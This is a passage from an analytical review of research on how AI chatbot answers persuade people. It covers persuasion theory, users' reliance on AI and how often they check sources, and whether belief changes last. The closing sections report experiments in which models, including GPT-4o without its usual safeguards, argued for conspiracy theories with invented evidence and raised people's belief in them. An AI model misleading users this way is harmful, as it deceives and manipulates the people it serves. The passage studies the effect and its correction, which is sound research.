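It is weaker evidence that there is only one process. If distracted students had merely failed to take in the résumé, Whittaker's expertise should have made no difference to them. Yet in the third experiment they tended to favour the exam more when he was not an expert, which neither theory predicts. The résumé may also have biased the attentive students' thoughts. Kruglanski and Thompson asked students to list their thoughts, and found that the long résumé had its effect through thoughts about the exam in general and arguments the students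 had come up with themselves, not through thoughts about the arguments in Whittaker's letter. They took this as evidence against central-route processing, which researchers had usually measured by thoughts about the message. But Petty and Cacioppo's definition of elaboration includes drawing one's own inferences, so their supporters could say that the résumé had biased the students' elaboration.

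The article attracted fifteen commentaries, including one by Petty and colleagues, and *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999) replied to them. Petty and Briñol (2006), in *Understanding Social Judgment*, later restated the case for several processes. They imagined a shampoo advertisement with an attractive person and five good reasons to buy the product. The person's looks could work as a cue by making viewers feel good, or as an argument by showing what the shampoo does for hair. The person's looks could also make viewers think harder or more favourably, or give them confidence in the thoughts they already have, as in self-validation.

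Petty and Briñol accepted that each of these processes could end with a step such as "if it gets my hair clean, I like it". They still thought it useful to distinguish them, because the earlier steps differ and the processes lead to different predictions. If an attractive person works only as a cue, she should help sell an air conditioner as well as a shampoo, but her looks are an argument only for the shampoo. So distracted viewers should respond to her in both advertisements, and attentive viewers only in the shampoo one. The example also avoids the problem of length, because the same picture is used in every role.

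Researchers could apply the same test to AI answers. A reference to the *Encyclopedia Britannica* is good evidence about where the Olympics took place but has little bearing on whether tipping is unfair. If readers treat the reference as a cue, it should make both answers more persuasive. If they weigh it as evidence, it should mainly make the answer about the Olympics more persuasive.

The dispute is partly about what to count as a separate process. Kruglanski and Thompson agreed that one piece of information can support different conclusions through different rules, and Petty and Briñol replied that the Elaboration Likelihood Model had already made all of the unimodel's predictions about persuasion. Arguments have no special power to reverse a stance in either theory. In the unimodel, how far someone's view moves depends on how relevant the evidence seems to her and how much of it she takes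 in. The word "undoubtedly" could therefore reverse the view of a reader who thinks the AI uses it carefully, while the number of Olympic athletes has no effect on her.

### What happens when the source has a different label

A direct way to study a cue is to change it while keeping the answers the same. Boissin, Costello and colleagues did this with the label on the source in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (PNAS Nexus, 2025). They asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, or another belief that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against the belief over two rounds of conversation. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert", and also varied whether the model wrote in a neutral or a more human style.

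Confidence fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale for conspiracy theories and by about 5 points for the other beliefs. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. This counts against the idea that the conversations worked because people see AI as unusually impartial.

Some participants may not have believed the label. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in terms that implied a human, while 21% suspected an AI and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. The dropout rate was higher in the expert group (47.5%) than in the AI group (42.7%), but the result held when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out kept their original belief.

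The study gives less evidence about cues in general. It compared two sources that people might trust about equally and included none that they would clearly distrust. Participants also chose and explained the beliefs themselves, so many probably cared about the topic. The Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts that a source label will matter less to people who are thinking hard. A similar label could have more effect on someone judging a random claim, as participants did in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

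The lack of a difference between the groups also doesn't show that people weighed the facts. Both groups received detailed replies, and the amount of detail could have impressed them equally. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested eight versions of such conversations on 1,297 people and found that the effect persisted after most changes, but not when the facts were removed. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, quotes Boissin as saying that her result "does not mean that source effects never matter".

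A later study did find an effect. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, had people debate a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 with a chatbot. They told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a person, such as a journalist or a communication student:

| Group | Average change in confidence (points) | Crossed the midpoint into scepticism |
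|---|---|---|
| AI label | −7.1 | 12% |
| Human label | about −13 | 18% |
| No debate about the theory | +0.8 | Under 1% |

The human label produced a significantly larger average change than the AI label, and it may well have increased reversals too. With the human label, 18% of people crossed the midpoint, compared with 12% with the AI label. The estimated odds of crossing were about 1.6 times as high with the human label, with an uncertainty range of 0.9 to 2.9. The difference in crossings was not significant (p = .13), but with fewer than 200 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference. A yes-or-no measure such as crossing the midpoint discards much of the information in a rating, so researchers will often detect a shift before they detect a change in reversals.

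Ballot and colleagues may have somewhat overestimated the difference between the labels, because they excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human and who may also have been harder to persuade. The remaining participants saw the supposedly human partner as more neutral, and this perception statistically accounted for part of the label's effect. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people who care about a topic may use the source as additional evidence rather than as a shortcut, which is close to the single-route theory.

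Other labels can matter too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people given the stronger of two treatments about political bias were less likely to call the model persuasive after talking to it (d = −0.31) and less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20).

### An experiment that could separate the accounts

To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to run an experiment that varies the quality of the details, the reader's involvement and the tone independently. Suppose they ask residents of a town to rate the claim that replacing a junction's traffic lights with a roundabout would reduce injuries. They tell half the residents that their own council will decide next year, and the other half that the junction is in a distant country. Each resident then reads an AI's answer that opposes their initial view.

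For readers who doubt the claim, the strong version of the answer reports injuries at similar junctions before and after the change, and compares them with those at junctions that kept their lights. The weak version gives equally precise figures on the number and width of the country's roundabouts. Both versions have the same length and number of statistics and citations. Each comes in a hedged, a plain and an emphatic tone, making 12 conditions in all. Another group rates the claim twice without reading an answer.

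After the answer, participants rate the claim again, say how sure they are of their rating and list the thoughts they had while reading. They give another rating two weeks later. In an experiment from 1985, Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker returned to their participants after 10 to 14 days, but, as Kruglanski and Thompson pointed out, they had paired the strong arguments with a prestigious source and the weak ones with an obscure source. Varying details and tone separately would avoid that problem. The accounts predict different results:

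| Account | Reversals and shifts | Thoughts and follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments reverse, cues only shift | Strong details add reversals. Tone changes ratings but adds no reversals, even among readers near the midpoint. | People who change sides mostly list thoughts about the details. |
| Elaboration Likelihood Model | Strong details matter more to involved readers, and tone matters more to uninvolved ones, for both reversals and shifts. | Involved readers write more about the merits of the details. Their changes outlast equally large changes in uninvolved readers. |
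| Single-route theory | The same pattern, provided that readers can take in the tone more easily than the details. | Changes last if people thought thoroughly about the evidence, including evidence about the source. |
| Everyone moves alike | Answers that produce equal shifts in readers with the same starting scores also produce equal numbers of reversals. | No particular prediction. |
| Mixture of adopters and adjusters | Readers with the same starting score split into two groups. Better answers mainly enlarge the group that adopts the AI's view. | No particular prediction, since people can adopt an answer by either route. |
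| Fewer moves away | Plain and emphatic answers reduce moves away from the AI and change other responses little. | Readers of hedged answers may list more doubts about the AI. |

Several of these accounts could be true together. For example, the mixture describes how people's ratings move, while the Elaboration Likelihood Model concerns why they move and how long the change lasts.

The experiment would need about 600 people in each of two groups to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in reversals from 40% to 48%. Testing whether the effect of the details depends on involvement would take several times as many. Each participant could judge only a few claims, because listing their thoughts after every answer would soon make them read more carefully than usual.

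The Elaboration Likelihood Model and the single-route theory would still be hard to tell apart, because they predict nearly the same results when the tone is conveyed briefly and the details are long. Researchers could add a version that swaps the lengths, with a page about the AI's past accuracy on road safety and one sentence of evidence about injuries. The single-route theory predicts that the AI's record would then matter more to involved readers, and the sentence about injuries would matter more to uninvolved ones. Petty and Briñol could also accept the result for the AI's record, since an involved reader may treat a good record as an argument. They would find it harder to explain why uninvolved readers responded to the quality of the evidence while involved readers did not.

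## How chatbot users differ from the readers in persuasion experiments

The residents in the roundabout experiment would read each answer to the end because the researchers would ask them to. Many chatbot users skim. The Elaboration Likelihood Model still applies to them, because it assumes that people want correct attitudes but that the effort they make to reach them varies. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo borrowed other psychologists' descriptions of people as "lazy organisms" and "cognitive misers". A user who glances at an answer and accepts it is an ordinary example of the peripheral route. The model predicts that she will rely more on cues such as the answer's length, tone and citations.

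Other features of chatbot use are harder to fit into the Elaboration Likelihood Model. Suppose a tenant whose landlord has kept her deposit asks a chatbot whether this is legal, because she knows no housing law. She asks two follow-up questions, then has the chatbot write him a letter. The students in the 1981 experiment, by contrast, heard an argument they hadn't requested, about an exam they understood, and then had to say what they thought of it.

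### Asking for an answer

The tenant has little reason to suspect that anyone is trying to persuade her. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes the persuasion knowledge model, a theory that people who recognise an attempt to persuade them may resist it or examine it more critically. Someone who has asked a question and received a reply may never start to do either.

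A chatbot user who thinks she is only getting information can still be persuaded in Petty and Cacioppo's sense, because they count any attitude change that results from a communication as persuasion, whatever its author intended. But the messages in their main experiments argued openly for a proposal, so the results may not apply to users like her.

Ordinary chatbot answers contain plenty of material that could persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, turned 40 popular Reddit posts into questions about marketing, politics, mental health and how things work. Five language models answered them in 6,000 conversations with simulated users, who replied in 15 styles, such as argumentative or emotional. The researchers told the models to be persuasive in some conversations and gave them minimal instructions in others. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then checked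 all the models' replies, including its own, for 40 persuasive techniques.

Even with minimal instructions, the models used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts. The most common technique was "logical appeal", which appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the comments. When told to persuade, the models used logical appeal in 77.4% of replies and encouraged users to reflect in only 3.7%, much less often than with minimal instructions.

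A reply can contain a persuasive technique without persuading anyone, as Poungpeth and colleagues note, so the figure of nearly 100% is less alarming than it sounds. No real users took part in the study. Logical appeal was most common (82%) in answers to requests for simple explanations, where the user has asked for reasons. The replies also tended to be long, which gave them more chances to contain at least one technique. Two experts who labelled a sample of the replies agreed well overall (kappa = 0.85) but less well when every technique counted equally (0.60), so the figures for rare techniques are less reliable.

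### Caring about an answer without being able to judge it

The tenant badly wants the right answer, but she asked because she couldn't work it out herself, so she may have to rely on cues. Involvement made the Missouri students more sensitive to good arguments partly because any student can judge arguments about exams. Involvement may have much less effect on people who ask about things they don't understand.

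Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied an extreme case. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some also had access to an AI's advice, which was nearly always wrong because the researchers had chosen details that seldom appear in online text. In some experiments, participants could also win money for right answers and lose it for wrong ones:

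| Experiment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |

In Study 3, people were a little more careful when money was at stake, asking the AI about 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 when it wasn't. But they still said "I don't know" far less often than people who had no AI and no money at stake.

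Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change how much people think they need to know before they answer. A simpler explanation, consistent with participants' confidence ratings, is that people may have kept the same standard and wrongly felt that they met it. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, average confidence rose from 30% without AI to 76% with it. When a right answer earned 10 cents and a wrong one cost 10 cents, answering was worthwhile for anyone with a better than even chance of being right. Participants with AI were 73.5% confident on average, so answering seemed worthwhile, but they lost about 6 cents per question.

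The researchers argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain these results, because the advice was usually wrong, but participants had no way of knowing that. Someone who has often received correct facts from AI has some reason to trust it about a uniform. The researchers also found that three stronger models often answered correctly on all but the hardest question. Participants readily accepted advice they couldn't check, but the experiments don't show that this was foolish.

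In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. With no money at stake, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%, much as they had when participants chose whether to ask. The effect therefore doesn't seem to depend on people asking for the advice.

### How often people open the sources

A user who can't judge an answer could open its sources, but few people do. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* describes browsing data that 900 US adults shared in 2025. According to figures quoted in *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a link in the summary in only 1% of visits. Google doesn't show summaries at random, so part of the difference between 8% and 15% may come from the kinds of question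 people asked. *Research Shows Google AI Mode Sends Less Clicks* (Montti, 2026) describes a later study of more than 1,000 users, which found that Google's AI Mode also sends fewer clicks to websites.

*AI Overview Click Data Reveals Unexpected User Behavior Patterns For Marketers* (Jarboe, 2026) reports a source click rate of 50% among daily users of Google's AI summaries and 14% among occasional users. These rates look very different from Pew's figure, but they could be consistent with it if they are shares of people who have ever clicked. Someone who clicks on a source in 1% of visits has a 14% chance of having clicked at least once after 15 visits, and a 50% chance after 69.

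People rarely check chatbots' sources. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants checked references most often with ChatGPT, but even then they hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references. Better design may help only a little. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of displaying citations and found that people browsed them more in a sidebar than in a list they had to expand, but with every design they opened the full text of a source less than once per round.

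Users who don't open a chatbot's sources aren't necessarily taking the peripheral route. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* suggests that users relied on how plausible the answers seemed. A user might find an answer plausible because it reads smoothly, which would make fluency a cue. She might also have compared it with what she already knows, which counts as elaboration.

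A chatbot user who accepts an answer merely because it has citations is relying on a poor cue. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models' answers about the news. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its responses and was right 85.0% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and was right 93.7% of the time. Across all six models, the correlation between citation rate and accuracy was weak and not significant (0.31, p = .54). Six models are too few to rule out a real relationship, and a user of one chatbot would need to compare the accuracy of that chatbot's answers with and without citations.

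### Handing over the thinking

Some users may not try to judge the answer at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of risks from human-like AI, warns that users may "cease to treat their outputs as claims requiring evaluation". Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's answer as her own with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool one part of a task, such as long division, and stays in charge of the rest.

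Shaw and Nave tested this with seven reasoning problems that have tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. In the first experiment, 238 people could consult a chatbot, which randomly gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, and another 121 had no chatbot.

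Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half the problems. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong ones 79.8% of the time. People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with one solved 71.0% when it had the correct answer and 31.5% when it didn't. People with a chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77.0% against 65.3%).

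The figure of 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway. Many participants would have given them without any help. Access to the chatbot wasn't harmful on balance either. If a share p of its answers are correct, the results imply that people with access would solve this percentage of the problems:

71.0p + 31.5(1 − p)

This is higher than 45.8% whenever p is above about 0.36. If people behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would solve about 67% of the problems. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be a sensible policy.

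Surrender may also be just a new name for taking the peripheral route. Some of the results fit this reading. In the first experiment, people were more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on an intelligence test.

People high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, consulted the chatbot less often, but those who did consult it were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. The Elaboration Likelihood Model predicts that such people will examine a message more closely, but here they seem mostly to have avoided it. Most persuasion experiments can't detect this avoidance because they give everyone the message.

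Shaw and Nave's third experiment comes closer to the classic pattern. Some of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and were told after each problem whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%). The gap between how often people followed correct and wrong answers was therefore about 35 percentage points in the group with rewards and feedback, compared with about 8 in the other group, much as involvement had widened the gap between the effects of strong and weak arguments in Missouri.

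Money made much less difference to the film questions. One likely reason is that payment can motivate people but can't give them the ability to answer. With effort, they can work out the price of a ball, but not the colour of a uniform they never noticed. The comparison is rough, however, because Shaw and Nave combined the payments with feedback that exposed the chatbot's errors.

In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people solve fewer problems but didn't detectably change how well they distinguished the chatbot's correct answers from its wrong ones. Limiting people's ability to think about the answers therefore had less effect than the Elaboration Likelihood Model might predict.

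Users who don't want a view of their own are a more serious problem for the Elaboration Likelihood Model. The model assumes that people want to hold correct attitudes, but the tenant may only want her money back. Her letter may state that the landlord has broken the law, and she can send it without deciding whether that is true. If she never forms an attitude, neither route describes what happened.

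Students using AI for schoolwork may be in a similar position. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them, and attributed this to cognitive surrender. But students who mainly wanted to finish their homework would probably show the same result.

Ratings can miss this kind of delegation. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) studied software engineering students, who described giving up their judgment over what the AI was doing. The researchers learned this only from written comments and focus groups, as the survey's multiple-choice items did not detect it. The slider that Wu and colleagues used could miss it too. Delegation also isn't permanent. Some students had regained control by making the AI work in small steps they could test, or by editing its plan before it wrote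 any code.

### Whether text that looks like reasoning works as reasoning

Poungpeth and colleagues place AI persuasion mainly on the central route because the AI replies contained so many logical appeals. They place human persuasion, with its emotional appeals and personal stories, nearer the peripheral route. Hölbling and colleagues suggest something similar. But in the Elaboration Likelihood Model, the routes differ in how readers process a message, and the form of the text doesn't determine that. For example, a numbered list of reasons can impress someone who hasn't considered whether any of them is good.

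Emotional material can also be an argument. Petty and Cacioppo accepted that people can scrutinise feelings as well as facts when those feelings are relevant to the merits of an issue. For example, a former tenant's account of a miserable winter is useful evidence for someone deciding whether to rent the same flat.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence about how people respond to AI arguments. A persuader had to convince a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that changed its choice only when the facts favoured another proposal, given its assigned values. OpenAI's o3 did very well when it could see the target's information and values. When it had to ask the target for them, it did no better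 than chance, while human persuaders did moderately well.

With people as targets, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, but the difference was significant only when o3 could see what the targets knew and valued. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people, for example through rhetoric, without planning around their states of mind. If so, people responded to something that had no effect on the program, possibly including cues.

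People might also be easier to persuade than the program because they volunteer information, a possibility Moore and colleagues partly recognise when they mention that human targets can be cooperative. The program answered questions but never volunteered anything. If a person said what she cared about without being asked, o3 could tell her the facts that mattered to her, and she could be persuaded by weighing them carefully. The experiment therefore doesn't clearly show which route persuasion took. Danry and colleagues' finding that illogical explanations misled people less is better evidence that at least some readers follow an AI's reasoning.

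### How a user's questions shape the answer

In 1981, Petty and colleagues could vary involvement and argument quality separately because they had recorded every message in advance. In a conversation, the two are hard to separate. If the tenant cares a lot about her deposit, she will probably ask more questions and receive arguments that address her doubts. She will also see more figures, more citations and more confident prose. If involved users changed their minds more, researchers couldn't tell whether those users had thought harder about the arguments, received better ones or seen more cues.

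Follow-up questions can also improve a user's ability to judge the answer. Petty and Cacioppo wrote that people who are motivated but unable to examine arguments may take the central route later, once they gain the ability. The tenant can ask what a legal term means, then reread the original answer with a better understanding of it. But her understanding would still depend on the chatbot's explanation, so she could think carefully and still not notice a mistake in it.

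In the simulated conversations that Poungpeth and colleagues studied, the models' techniques depended more on the topic than on the user's manner. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health, compared with 19.6% overall. The models used a similar mix of techniques for most of the 15 user styles, although they gave more evidence (by 11.8 points) when users asked factual questions.

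Researchers have little reliable evidence on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive than a single message. Hölbling and colleagues pooled 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders from seven studies, with 17,422 participants. AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.09), but results varied a lot between studies. Hölbling's team searched for studies in May 2025, before Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could outperform elite debaters, so the average probably understates what current systems can do.

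Hölbling and colleagues found that AI did slightly worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations, but the difference was not significant when they examined format alone (−0.05, interval −0.20 to 0.10). After they also adjusted for model and topic, the difference grew to −0.49 (interval −0.77 to −0.22). They warn that this estimate may come from overfitting, because they fitted six coefficients to 12 results.

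Another reason to doubt the adjusted estimate is that it depends heavily on comparing two studies that differed in much more than format. All the comparisons with Claude used conversations, while all those with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 used single messages. Only GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health.

The estimate measures AI's advantage over human persuaders, which can grow because humans do worse in conversations. For example, people who have to type their replies quickly may argue less well than people who have time to write an essay. So even a reliable estimate wouldn't show that talking to a chatbot changes people's beliefs more than reading one of its answers.

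### Laboratory conditions and ordinary use

All the studies in Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis recruited participants from online panels, and Wu and colleagues did the same. The table gives the main differences between experiments like theirs and ordinary chatbot use, with the probable effect of each on the results:

| Laboratory condition | Ordinary use | Probable bias in the results |
|---|---|---|
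| Researchers pay people to read every answer | People skim or stop reading | Overstates the influence of the content, and understates that of cues |
| People earn a bonus for accuracy | People may only want to finish a task | Overstates how carefully people judge answers, if they are able to judge them |
| People must rate a claim before reading the answer | People often ask because they have no view | Overstates reversals |
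| People see their first rating when they give the second | Nothing reminds people of their earlier view | Understates shifts, if people want to seem consistent |
| Researchers choose the claims | People ask about their own problems | Overstates the influence of cues on questions that matter to people |
| Researchers write the answers in advance | People can raise objections and ask for explanations | Probably understates persuasion |
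| People may not look anything up | People can check, but seldom do | Slightly overstates reliance on AI |

The first two conditions make people read more carefully than usual, while random claims make them care less. An experiment that combines all three, like Wu and colleagues', could overstate or understate the influence of an answer's arguments. Paid participants may also hurry through a study, which would make them more like ordinary users. Petty and Cacioppo acknowledged a similar problem in their own field. Laboratory researchers can choose topics with strong, comprehensible arguments and settings in which people pay attention, but campaigners and advertisers often can't.

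Required ratings probably distort the number of reversals most. In the film experiments, up to 44% of responses without AI were "I don't know", but Wu and colleagues' slider had no such option. A participant with no idea might choose 45%, then move to 80% after the AI told her that the claim was true. That would count as a reversal, although she had no real view to reverse. The tenant also has no real view before she asks her question. She acquires a belief about housing law, so it makes little sense to ask whether she has switched sides.

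Requiring ratings may matter less when comparing kinds of answer, since participants had to give them in every condition. But if detail mainly persuades people who have no view, its effect on reversals in the experiment would poorly predict its effect on people who have one.

Researchers could avoid several of these problems by working with a chatbot that people already use. They could randomly vary the detail or tone of its answers, with users' consent, and record whether people open a source, ask the question again or change a draft. People would bring their own questions and wouldn't have to rate anything. But the researchers would have to infer beliefs from behaviour, which is difficult because a user can send a letter without believing what it says.

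## Whether belief changes caused by AI last

Suppose the tenant's dispute over her deposit reaches a hearing two months after she asked the chatbot about it. She may have forgotten most of its answer but still believe that the landlord broke the law, and she may have to defend that belief against his lawyer. According to Petty and Cacioppo's model, how well she defends it depends partly on how she came to believe it.

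### Why the route should affect durability

If the tenant compared the chatbot's reasons with her lease and what she knew about the landlord, she should find it easier to recall those reasons at the hearing and use them to answer objections. If she accepted the answer only because the chatbot sounded sure, the lawyer could make her doubt it just by pointing out that chatbots make mistakes.

A lasting change in belief did not necessarily come by the central route, because repeated cues can also make an attitude last. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo also suggested that people may become more interested in a product or candidate, and better informed, after buying the product or voting for the candidate. They can then acquire reasons for an opinion that began with a cue. Someone who asks a chatbot about her rights every week and always gets the same confident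 answer could come to believe it firmly, either through repetition or because she later learns reasons for it.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provided the first major evidence that a conversation with AI can change beliefs for months. The first study's analysis covered 774 Americans who had each described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarised each theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the theory with 60% of the participants, responding to the evidence they had given. The others discussed an unrelated topic with it, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

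Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had discussed their theory than in the comparison group. Of those who had discussed it, 27.4% ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the comparison group. The researchers contacted participants again after 10 days and after two months. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month follow-up, belief changed by an estimated 0.03 points, with an interval from about −2.2 to 2.3. About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their original beliefs, the effect was still 12.7 points, about three-quarters of its original size.

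The conversations also weakened belief in theories they didn't cover. Participants rated 15 well-known theories at the start. For the theories they initially believed, ratings fell by 9.4 points among participants who had a conversation about their chosen theory and by 3.3 points in the comparison group. This difference of 6.1 points was still 5.3 points after two months.

In June 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers about problems with the study. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Costello as saying none of the conclusions would change. It also reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his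 students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

In September 2026 the researchers posted corrected data in their archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The first study now has 748 participants and the second has 1,346. The researchers still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the drop remained after two months. The original paper's figures may therefore be slightly off, but its main result appears to stand.

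### Voters after a month

Changes in support for political candidates seem to fade faster. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied conversations with chatbots that campaigned for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, more than 2,300 Americans took part in the late summer of 2024. They rated their support for the candidates out of 100, then talked with a chatbot for about six minutes. Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris one.

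Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later. If the same share remained in both groups, Harris voters were still a little over a point closer to Trump, and Trump voters were less than a point closer to Harris. Vargiu and Nai see this as evidence against the criticism that the initial shifts were volatile and didn't matter. That seems fair, although most of the effect had gone.

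The difference between conspiracy believers and voters doesn't necessarily mean that the believers took the central route and the voters the peripheral one. Vargiu and Nai also report that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of the chatbots' success with voters. The voters spent the next month in an election campaign, surrounded by messages from both sides, whereas someone who gives up a theory about the moon landing might not hear about it again for months. A voter could weigh a chatbot's facts carefully, then weigh the other side's just as carefully and change her mind back.

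The two studies also differed in other ways. Support for a candidate rests on many considerations, so a few new facts are only a small part of what a voter weighs. The conspiracy believers had told the AI exactly which evidence convinced them, so it could address that evidence directly. The voters also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have limited even the initial effect.

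Facts can have lasting effects on political beliefs. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) describes a treatment that gave people a large amount of accurate, balanced information. The treatment durably increased Republicans' confidence in US elections and their belief that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free from widespread fraud. Earlier attempts to change these beliefs with facts had failed. The amount of information may explain the difference, but researchers would have to randomly assign people to receive more or less of it to establish that.

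### When AI argues for a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, first released in January 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. They tested whether AI could also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories, and whether a correction could undo the effect. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. The researchers then told participants who had heard arguments for their theory that the AI had misled them. A second AI rebutted the first AI's false claims, and participants rated the theory again.

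One participant was unsure whether the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour, and rated the idea at 49%. The rating rose to 99% after GPT-4o argued for the idea with invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction.

The average changes were much smaller. The table shows them in points for the first two experiments:

| Model | AI argued for the theory | Correction | Net change after both | AI argued against the theory (separate group) |
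|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −19.2 | −5.8 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −15.4 | −3.2 | −12.9 |

The net changes differ slightly from the sums of the two steps, probably because the researchers estimated them with different statistical models.

In both experiments, the AI moved people about as far towards a theory as away from it. But in the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguments for a theory more often produced small changes. This mix of large and small changes resembles the way some readers adopt an answer outright while others adjust their views only a little.

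In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims. Its arguments against a theory still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but its arguments for a theory raised belief by only 4.6, partly because the model sometimes argued against a theory it was supposed to support. It could still increase belief in a false theory by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

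The fourth experiment used newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories regardless of its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points among people who were supposed to hear it argue in favour.

### What the correction shows about resistance

The correction left people less convinced of the theory than they had been at the start, so Costello and colleagues conclude that it more than undid the AI's influence. The correction looks less effective when these people are compared with those who heard only arguments against the theory. In the first experiment, belief ended 12.1 points below its starting level among people who heard only arguments against the theory, but only 5.8 points below among those who heard arguments for it and then a correction. In the second experiment, the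 drops were 12.9 and 3.2 points.

The misleading conversation may therefore have left some influence that the correction didn't remove. Or the correction may have been a less persuasive conversation, because it focused on particular false claims and people could end it after one message. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the same correction to people who had not heard the misleading arguments.

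The results may seem to conflict with the Elaboration Likelihood Model, which holds that beliefs people form by weighing strong arguments should resist attack. In the first experiment, participants rated the AI's arguments for the theories at 4.1 out of 5 for strength, slightly higher than its arguments against them, yet they gave up their new beliefs almost at once.

But a careful reader should give up a belief when she learns that the evidence for it was invented. A reader who simply trusted the AI should also give it up when she learns that the AI misled her. The correction discredited both the evidence and the source, so it should work through either route. Some people may also have lowered their ratings because they didn't want to seem gullible.

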